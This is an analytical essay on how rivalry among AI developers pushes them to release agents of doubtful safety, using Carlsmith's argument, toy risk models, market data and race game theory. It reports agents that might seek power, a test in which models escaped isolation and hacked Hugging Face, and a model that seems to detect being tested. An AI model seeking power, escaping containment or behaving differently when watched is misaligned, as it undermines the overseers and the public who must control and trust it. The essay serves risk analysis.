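# Race pressure and the release of AI agents whose safety is in doubt

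## Why anyone would release an AI agent they doubt

An AI agent is an AI system that makes and carries out plans to reach goals with little step-by-step human direction. Companies already use agents to write software, search for security flaws and do parts of scientific research. The firms that build the most capable agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers and investors. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, compete over the same technology. A developer that fears losing to a rival may release an agent earlier and with less testing than it would if it had no rivals. The potential harm is greatest if agents are prone to misaligned power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping influence, resources or access in ways their developers did not intend.

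*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) accepts that developers usually have strong reasons not to release unsafe products. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Unsafe products also tend to lose money. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more. A house-cleaning robot that kills the cat would not be profitable either. Hardly anyone will deploy an openly misbehaving agent on purpose, because it is useless. Carlsmith is more worried about an agent that does valuable work and behaves well in every test, but whose developers still cannot rule out that it will seek power later.

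Some developers now seem to be in roughly this position. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources for the claim that many employees of the two firms no longer believe their unreleased models can be sold safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Both firms replied that they are prepared to slow down.

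### Where competition enters the argument

Carlsmith is concerned with agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that plan with a fairly accurate understanding of what gaining power would do for them. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The labels used here for the premises come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

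1. Possibility: by 2070 people will be able to build such agents at an affordable cost.
2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: agents that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed agents will meet situations in which they do seek power, with very costly results.
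5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith does not treat any of this as settled. He put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Thorstad thinks the case for premises 3 and 4 is weak. He points out that money helps with most goals, yet most people do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. Likewise, power could be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it to the point of disempowering everyone. If he is right, doubts about an agent mostly concern smaller harms, such as stolen data or damaged systems, though rivalry could still push developers into accepting too many of these.

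Competition affects the chain at four points, starting with the incentive to build agents at all. Running a company or a military campaign seems to require planning, and having a person approve each step slows the system down. A firm that keeps the person in place may fall behind one that doesn't. Plenty of other useful work, such as translation, may not need a planning agent, and Carlsmith allows that agents could turn out to be a minor part of the economy.

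Competition also reduces the time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend, because effort spent on alignment does not go into making the next model more capable. The time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer is the system's safety cost (Carlsmith uses the related term "alignment tax"). For instance, Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the release of Astra, its most powerful model, by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. A delay that long matters little unless a competitor is close behind, in which case the developer may lose its lead.

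Carlsmith illustrates the decision to deploy with a thought experiment in which scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a good chance. Some people would put them to work anyway. Those who refused would lose elections to those who didn't, and fall behind their business and military competitors.

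Finally, competition makes it harder to notice and stop an agent that is seeking power. A visible failure might prompt recalls, new laws or international agreements. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough, but he also describes how they could fail. Even if every careful developer knows that existing agents are unsafe, a few careless ones might keep using them, pressuring the rest to follow. People who try to defend themselves with safer but weaker AI systems would start at a disadvantage.

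### Why internal use counts as deployment

Carlsmith considers a system deployed once it leaves testing and gains influence on the real world, even if it is used only inside the company that built it. A system that only gives instructions has influence if people follow them. A model that writes its developer's code or helps design its own successor has plenty of influence before any customer uses it.

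Mills describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model from the public prevents misuse by customers but does little about misaligned power-seeking. It may not relieve competitive pressure either, since a firm that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains on its rivals.

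A system can also gain influence without anyone deciding that it should. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Carlsmith calls this kind of event unintentional deployment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) likewise lists involuntary and voluntary deployment as separate routes to disaster. Rivalry affects involuntary deployment only indirectly, through how carefully a developer contains a system under test.

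### How a developer decides

To explain voluntary release, Carlsmith asks why a developer whose agent is in fact misaligned would deploy it instead of testing it further, retraining it or scrapping it. The decision depends partly on what the developer believes about the agent. How accurate those beliefs are depends on how much effort went into testing, how good the tools were, how closely the tests resembled real use, how much past experience there is with similar failures, and whether the agent deceives its testers.

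The decision also depends on the benefits and drawbacks that the developer cares about, which Carlsmith works out separately for an aligned and a misaligned agent. Profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and the hope of curing diseases are all reasons to release the agent. Some of these apply even if the agent is misaligned, because it may earn money for years before it causes trouble, or because the developer expects to contain the trouble. The reasons against release are the poor sales of an unreliable product, lawsuits, regulators, damage to the firm's reputation, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everybody else.

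He lists two further reasons for release: a perceived need to keep up with a competitor, and a desire to stop someone else from deploying a comparable system first. Only these two would disappear entirely if the developer had no rivals, though the desire for power would weaken, since part of power's value lies in having more of it than others do. The need to keep up concerns the developer's own position, but even a developer that cares only about public safety can be tempted to release first if it believes the other agent would be worse.

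Carlsmith presents the framework as a diagram and calls it a toy model. It also fits on one line:

release now if (1 − p) × A + p × M > W

Here p is the probability the developer assigns to the agent being misaligned, A is the value of release to the developer if the agent is aligned, M is the value of release if it is misaligned, and W is the value of the best alternative, such as more testing.

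A hypothetical example shows how a rival can change a firm's decision. Suppose that releasing an aligned agent is worth $10 billion to a firm and releasing a misaligned one costs it $40 billion. Six more months of testing would catch any fault, but the delay in sales means that waiting is worth only $8 billion. The firm releases now if p, the probability that the agent is misaligned, is below 4%. If a rival would take part of the market during those six months, reducing the value of waiting to $5 billion, the firm releases now at any p below 10%. The firm accepts more risk because waiting has become less profitable, even though the agent and the evidence about it are the same. A developer that wants to release before a worse agent arrives reaches a similar result, because it thinks the other agent may do harm while it waits.

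Race pressure is the extra risk an actor accepts because it has rivals. In the example, it is six percentage points. Race intensity is how strong race pressure is overall, given the value of being first, how close the rivals are and how many there are.

### Three causes of a bad release

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish race pressure from mistaken belief and externalities. Carlsmith treats externalities and competition under one heading. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain dangerous deployments by disbelief in the danger, competition between firms and between governments, and systems that appear safe until they are in use. The first and third of these explanations involve mistaken belief.

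A developer may release an unsafe agent because it mistakenly believes the agent is safe. Suppose the true chance of misalignment is 20%, but good test results have persuaded the developer that it is 2%. The developer will release the agent even if it has no rivals. Such a mistake is plausible. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did better on alignment than any model the company had previously tested. The company also acknowledged that the model often shows signs of suspecting that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to The Straits Times.

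An externality is the harm a decision does to people other than the one who makes it. For example, if a firm is the only supplier of agents that run bank payments, a failure might bankrupt it, but it cannot lose more than it owns, while the banks' customers could lose far more in total. If a misaligned agent would cost the firm $40 billion and others $400 billion, a firm that had to count all the damage would release the agent only if p, the probability that it is misaligned, were below about 0.4%. If the firm counts only its own losses, it will release the agent at a p of up to 4%, even though it has no rival.

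Race pressure explains a release only if the firm would have held the agent back without rivals. For example, a firm that puts the risk at 8% might release its agent because a competitor has announced a launch for next month, when it would otherwise have kept testing.

The causes need different remedies. Better tests help a firm that is mistaken about its agent, but they don't stop a firm from knowingly risking other people's safety. Making firms pay for the damage they do addresses that problem. An agreement between rivals to wait would remove race pressure, but it wouldn't correct a firm's mistaken beliefs about its agent.

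These causes also reinforce one another. A firm in a hurry tests less, and so is more likely to be wrong about its agent. Race pressure also adds more to the risk a firm accepts when others bear part of the harm. If the firm in the example had to bear the full $440 billion, the rival's arrival would raise the risk it accepts only from about 0.4% to about 1.1%, instead of from 4% to 10%. Critch and Krueger class unsafe development races as a hazardous social condition, separate from the deployment events themselves. This seems right, since a race does harm by making several kinds of bad deployment more likely.

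Bales and colleagues discuss the objection that even a firm that cares only about profit will invest in safety, because catastrophe is bad for business. The objection is partly right, since the firm in the example would release its agent at any level of risk if it did not stand to lose $40 billion. But the objection holds only if the firm can foresee the danger. Bales and colleagues reply that if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee before deployment, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the means to prevent it.

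Race pressure is hard to measure because doing so requires comparing what a firm did with what it would have done without competitors. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026, days after the heads of both firms had called for a slowdown. The timing looks like rivalry, but it does not show that either firm took a risk it would otherwise have refused. OpenAI's new models were cheaper, faster versions of one it had launched earlier that month, and both firms were also under pressure to earn returns on very large investments.

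### When both firms cut corners

In practice, the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two firms must each choose between six months of testing and two. If both test for six months, they share the market and an accident is unlikely. If only one tests for two months, it takes most of the market. If both do, they still share the market, but an accident is more likely. Suppose also that each firm stands to lose more by coming second than by the added chance of an accident. Then each firm does better by testing for two months, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests for six, the firm takes most of the market, and if the rival tests for two, the firm avoids losing most of it.

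Both firms therefore test for two months. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. They would each prefer that both test for six months, but neither can bring that about alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be a bad outcome. If shorter testing added more to a firm's expected loss from accidents (the chance of one multiplied by its cost) than the firm could gain in market share, the equilibrium would be for both to test thoroughly.

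Carlsmith describes how a race might get worse step by step. One developer accepts more risk to stay ahead, its competitors accept more to keep up, and the first developer then has a reason to accept still more, until each has either raised its tolerance for risk or dropped out. He does not claim that this must happen. Drug companies also gain a good deal from being first, yet drug safety has not collapsed, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability limit how far a company can cut its standards. He thinks that whether AI developers face similar limits depends on actual firms and governments, and that abstract models cannot settle it.

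## What being first is worth, and how much risk it can justify

Rival firms have a reason to cut their tests short only if each would lose more by coming second than from the added chance of an accident. A firm's first-mover advantage is what it gains by arriving first rather than second with the same product or capability. If being first in a market is worth $10 billion to a firm and being second is worth $9 billion, the advantage is $1 billion, however large the market is. This advantage excludes any extra sales the firm makes because its product is better than its rival's.

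### Where the advantage comes from

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the business research on pioneering firms and traced their advantage to three sources. A pioneer may stay ahead technically because it has more experience or has won a patent race. It may acquire scarce assets before its competitors do. Its customers may also find it costly to switch to another supplier. Montgomery and Lieberman later added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

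All four have plausible counterparts in AI. A bank that has built its software around one developer's agent and trained its staff to use it would have to redo part of that work to switch suppliers. Records of where an agent fails in daily use can help its developer train the next one, and the developer with the most users can collect the most records. A leader may find it easier to get chips, experienced researchers and investors' money, which are all scarce. If other companies write their tools to fit the leader's product, that product can become the standard.

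Capital may matter most to the younger firms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in a year, roughly 150% of its revenue. A start-up with losses on that scale depends on its investors. If it grows more slowly than it promised, they may abandon it, and it then has to close or sell itself. For such a firm second place may be worth very little, even in a market with room for several suppliers. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he argues for compulsory insurance.)

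An early lead can also help a company win the next one. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of Samsung's memory chips. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each chip generation, when it had most of the market and little price competition, and it spent those profits on reaching the next generation first. AI developers could similarly spend their early revenue on developing the next generation, and they might also use their best agents to speed up research on better ones.

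### What a follower gains

Coming second also has benefits, because a follower can copy the pioneer's work, avoid its mistakes and wait until the technology is cheaper. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from 1981 in which imitators duplicated patented inventions at about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and 60% of the inventions were duplicated within four years. Imitation also became faster during the twentieth century. Competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter the market for major new products introduced around 1900, but only 3.4 years for those introduced from 1967 to 1986.

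The evidence on whether pioneers do better than later entrants is mixed. Among money market funds, the first firm to offer a new type of fund took 29% of the market on average, the second 19% and the third 6%. A pioneer's lead in profits is less durable than its lead in market share. In one large sample of businesses, pioneers earned more than followers for 12 to 14 years and less after that. A historical study of 36 product categories found that 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the firms that led their markets early on. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of the study's classifications, such as counting Xerox as a follower in copiers.

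Many studies also distort the effect of being first by leaving out firms that had failed and counting a later, successful entrant as the first. A successful pioneer may also have started with better staff or more money, in which case it would have done well entering second. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although being first helps in some circumstances.

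AI seems to lack some of those circumstances. A pioneer is easy to overtake when products improve quickly and customers mostly agree on which product is best. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in both profit and market share once third-generation networks arrived. AI models improve quickly, and buyers can compare them on the same tasks. But an agent with years of access to a company's records may be harder to replace than a phone contract.

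A follower can also learn about safety from the pioneer. If the pioneer's agent damages customers' systems, other developers find out what to test for. This makes waiting more attractive, but it weakens the incentive to pay for safety research, since competitors can use the results without sharing the cost.

### When second place is worth nothing

The business studies concern markets in which the loser can try again. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme possibility, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. For instance, a developer with far more capable AI than anyone else might be able to disable its competitors' computers or defeat their armies.

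Bostrom thinks that whether a single project gets such a lead depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project may well finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, several projects are likely to advance together, because workers move between projects, ideas leak and rivals copy. A six-month lead would be decisive in the fast case but unimportant in the slow one.

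### How much risk a developer accepts

A worked example shows why the value of second place matters so much. Suppose that being first with an agent is worth 100 to a developer, and that a disaster leaves the developer with 0. If the developer waits, it can remove all the risk from its own agent, but it loses 5% of whatever it would otherwise have earned. Let r be the chance that its agent causes a disaster if released now.

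Releasing now is worth 100 × (1 − r) on average. Without a rival, waiting is worth 95, so the developer releases now if r is below 5%.

Now add a rival that overtakes a waiting developer half the time, and whose own agent has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose second place is worth 20. The value of waiting then has two parts:

- Half the time the developer stays ahead and earns 95. This contributes 0.5 × 95 = 47.5.
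- Half the time the rival overtakes it. There is a 90% chance that the rival's agent causes no disaster, and the developer then earns 20 less the 5% cost of delay, which is 19. This contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 19 = 8.55.

Waiting is now worth about 56, so the developer releases at any risk up to about 44%. If second place is worth 90 instead, the second part becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 85.5, or about 38.5. Waiting is then worth about 86, so the developer releases only at a risk of up to about 14%.

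Race pressure is therefore 39 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second. The same calculation gives the highest acceptable risk for other values of second place and other chances of being overtaken:

| Value of second place | Rival overtakes 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first place is decisive) | 15% | 53% | 91% |
| 20 | 13% | 44% | 75% |
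| 90 | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| 100 (no first-mover advantage) | 6% | 10% | 14% |

Even in the bottom row, where the developer loses nothing by coming second, it accepts a risk of more than 5% because it worries that the rival's agent will cause a disaster, and the example assumes that releasing first prevents this. That assumption is doubtful, since the rival may release its agent anyway. If the rival always does, going first no longer avoids the rival's risk, and the developer accepts a risk of about 43% when second place is worth 20 and about 10% when it is worth 90.

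The toy model also ignores that the developer could lose something it already has in a disaster. If a disaster were worth −100 to the developer rather than 0, whoever caused it, the 44% would fall to about 24%. The model also ignores harm to everybody else, and it assumes that the developer knows r, which a developer unsure of its agent's safety does not. Waiting may not make the agent safe. If it removed only half the risk, a developer without a rival would release at a risk of up to about 9.5%, because waiting would achieve less. Finally, the model treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, whereas a real rival would respond to what the developer does.

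*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, also takes into account the size of the leader's head start. Two teams choose how heavily to use AI, which makes people richer but might kill everyone. The team that gets further wins, and the loser can consume only a fraction of what the winner does. If that fraction is 70%, then under Currie's main assumptions about growth and danger, a leader at least 3.6 units ahead can choose the level of AI use that is best for society without fear of being overtaken. With half that head start, it has to use more than three times as much AI to discourage the other team, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%. If the fraction were 80%, Currie's formula implies that a head start of about 2.3 units would be enough.

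As Currie acknowledges, nobody knows what these units correspond to in practice, so the percentages are not forecasts. But in both the thesis and the toy example, a developer takes less risk when second place is worth more and when its rival is further behind.

### How large the lead is now

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI systems into one capability score, the ECI. *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026) measures how long each top-scoring model kept the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 successive leaders up to June 2026. None of these led for as long as 100 days, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

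Epoch counts models rather than firms, so a company that replaces its own best model starts a new lead. This makes the leading firm's position look less secure than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led in succession for a total of 194 days. From April to October 2025 the leaders were OpenAI's o3, o3-pro and GPT-5, and the model that replaced GPT-5 was also OpenAI's. A firm has therefore been able to stay ahead for about half a year, though only by releasing a better model about every two months.

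The leads are also small. Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In its mid-2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error more than ten points wide.

Firms further back are also only months behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. The percentages mean little, since they depend on where the index places its zero, but the short lags support his conclusion.

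Revenue shows a similar pattern. The valuations and ratios that Trout gives for early 2025 imply that OpenAI's last annual revenue was about $4 billion and Anthropic's about $2 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at five times as much as Anthropic. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and both figures project recent revenue over a full year, which makes a fast-growing firm look larger than its annual accounts would. Even so, Anthropic has clearly caught up from far behind, despite OpenAI's early customers, data and fame.

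This suggests that second place in the market for AI models is worth closer to 90 than to 20, at least for a firm that can raise enough money to stay in business. Race pressure can still be strong, because the same data show that rivals are only weeks behind, so a developer that waits is very likely to lose its lead. In the table, a developer that is almost certain to be overtaken accepts a 21% risk even when second place is worth 90, while one with distant rivals accepts only 13% even when second place is worth just 20.

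### Whether a small lead could widen itself

The argument for expecting larger leads is that AI agents could speed up AI research. Suppose two firms are four months apart and the leader builds an agent that doubles the speed of its research. In the four months before the follower has a similar agent, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap between their best models has doubled. If later agents made research twelve times as fast, a four-month lag would amount to four years of progress at the old speed. The leader could also keep its best agent for internal use, which would make it harder to copy.

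Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is doing a growing share of the company's AI research and development. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent.

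Epoch AI's analysis of the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, provides some outside evidence. Contributors added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

But more output from programmers does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is compatible with its 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Experiments also need chips and time to run, and faster programming helps only a little with either.

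Epoch's index shows no sign of a runaway lead so far. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. These developments could explain the acceleration without AI having done the research. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year. If AI-assisted research were compounding, the rise should be getting faster, unless each further point has become harder to gain.

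None of this rules out a decisive lead later. The index covers only models that developers have released or described, and a firm's best internal model could be further ahead. The effect of automation may also be small until agents can do nearly all of the work, and then grow quickly, because the remaining human steps limit the overall pace. But there is little support for the claim that a lead of a few weeks is already decisive, and a firm that used it to justify releasing an agent whose safety is in doubt would be relying on a forecast.

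Developers may act on the forecast anyway. Trout points out that the heads of the leading firms describe human-level AI as something that could transform or end civilisation, and argues that their beliefs affect competition whether or not they are true. A developer that thinks first place will be decisive values second place at close to 0. If it also sees a 50% chance that a rival will overtake it, it will accept a 53% chance of disaster in the toy example. If second place is in fact worth 90, it should accept at most 14%.

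## A model of rivals who trade safety for speed

How much risk a developer accepts depends on what its rivals do, and they are making the same decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team chooses its precautions with the others' choices in mind. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and much of the later theory of AI races builds on it.

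### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

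For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6. The less capable team wins by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, the degree to which it minds a rival's safe victory. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. A firm has an enmity of 0.1 if second place is worth 90% as much to it as first, and 0.8 if second place is worth 20% as much.

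A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because competition is the only reason to hurry in the model. All the risk in the results below therefore comes from race pressure.

### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it.
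- It can cut its own safety until its score just beats the leader's. Because it starts Δ behind, its safety has to be slightly below s − Δ. It then wins, which is worth about s − Δ.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. The limit is the point at which the laggard is indifferent between its options:

(1 − e) × s = s − Δ

This gives the leader a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

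The more capable team wins in either case, so cutting corners does not change who builds the AI. The leader would much prefer to win with complete safety, and the laggard would be no worse off if the leader did so. But if the leader took more care, the laggard would have a reason to overtake it.

The model estimates the overall risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because giving up all precautions gains a team only one point of score. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, that point rarely makes up the difference between teams.

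The average gap between two teams is μ/3. At μ = 1 and e = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so it averages one third and the risk of disaster is about 67%. For any μ of at least e, the paper's formula for two teams simplifies to:

risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

At μ = 5 and e = 1, the risk is about 19%. At μ = 1, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to about 42%, and reducing it to 0.1 lowers the risk to about 10%. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows what μ is for AI.

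### More teams and more information

More enmity raises the risk in every version of the model, unless the risk is already zero. More teams usually raise it too, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. When teams know one another's capabilities and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83% at μ = 1 and from 19% to 39% at μ = 5.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The last case may sound odd, but they thought it described AI research at the time. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

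| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but can be careful if it is strong because it expects to win anyway.

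Learning a rival's capability can lead a strong team to take more risk. Suppose μ = 5 and e = 1, and the teams have capabilities of 4.9 and 4.8. If each team knows only its own capability, both choose complete safety. If each also knows the other's, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

The same knowledge can also make a race safer. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.75. Once it learns that it is 1.3 ahead, it chooses complete safety. At μ = 5, however, this knowledge more often reduces safety. The chance that two teams are within one point of each other is 36%, while the chance that both are weak enough to choose less than complete safety without knowing the other's capability is only 16%.

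When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge (as in the row for e = 0.5 and μ = 1). The effect of extra teams also changes if each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

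To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing technology. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret where enmity is high or capability matters a lot, but admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their case for secrecy covers information about how capable rivals are, not information about whether an AI is safe.

### How unsafe development spreads

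The teams in this model calculate their best choice exactly, but firms may instead copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more.

A race takes a fixed number of rounds at normal speed. In each round the developers earn something from their current products, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost in every round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and work at v times the normal speed, but each has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Conditional developers start out safe, then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

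If the race is short and the prize is large, income from the individual rounds hardly matters. Two safe developers share the prize, and each one's share can be counted as 1. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish v times as fast and so earn v times as much per round, provided they avoid disaster. Each therefore earns v × (1 − p) on average. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when this is less than 1:

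p > 1 − 1/v

With v = 1.5, p has to be above 33%.

Whether safe development spreads is a different question. A safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer earns 2v × (1 − p) against a safe rival and v × (1 − p) against an unsafe one. If a developer meets both kinds equally often, safety pays better only when 1 is more than 3v × (1 − p), or:

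p > 1 − 1/(3v)

With v = 1.5, this requires p to be above 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development tends to take over even though it leaves developers worse off as a group. At p = 60%, for instance, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.6 each. But an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 1.2, so others copy it. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the prize from the rest.

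Han and colleagues argue that below 33%, regulation to enforce safety would do harm, because unsafe development is faster and pays better on average. This conclusion is hard to accept for AI agents, since the model counts only what developers earn. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too, but this made little difference to short races, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize. Neither version counts harm to customers and the public, which might be far larger.

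In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and conditional developers protect safety because an unsafe developer gains an advantage for only one round before its rival copies it. In a short race, one round's advantage is enough to win everything. With the paper's main values for costs and income and no monitoring, conditional developers hold out against unsafe ones in a long race once p is above 25%. Developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe until p reaches 50%, so between these values the model implies that they are too careful, though this counts only their own earnings and ignores the effects on everyone else.

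AI firms seem to be in both situations, because they already earn a lot from their current products and may also expect a decisive prize within a few years. Imitation is also only a rough approximation of how people choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a race.

### If luck helps decide the winner

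In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner between close rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race. The chance of winning depends on the difference in scores and on a number, m, that measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, both rivals are equally likely to win. A rival with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time at m = 5 and 73% at m = 10. In the limit as m grows, the highest score always wins, and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

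Luck mostly makes the race safer, since cutting corners is less likely to change the result. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Rivals who know they are close have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, so they are the ones who become more careful when such a cut no longer guarantees victory.

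The result that knowing a rival's position is dangerous therefore depends on high enmity and a race in which small leads are decisive. Two other results are more robust. More enmity still leads to less safety, and teams that know nothing about their capabilities are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one than when it requires a new idea. If better AI comes mainly from enlarging known systems, the more decisive and more worrying case may apply. AI developers can test each other's released models but not their internal ones, so their situation falls somewhere between public and private knowledge.

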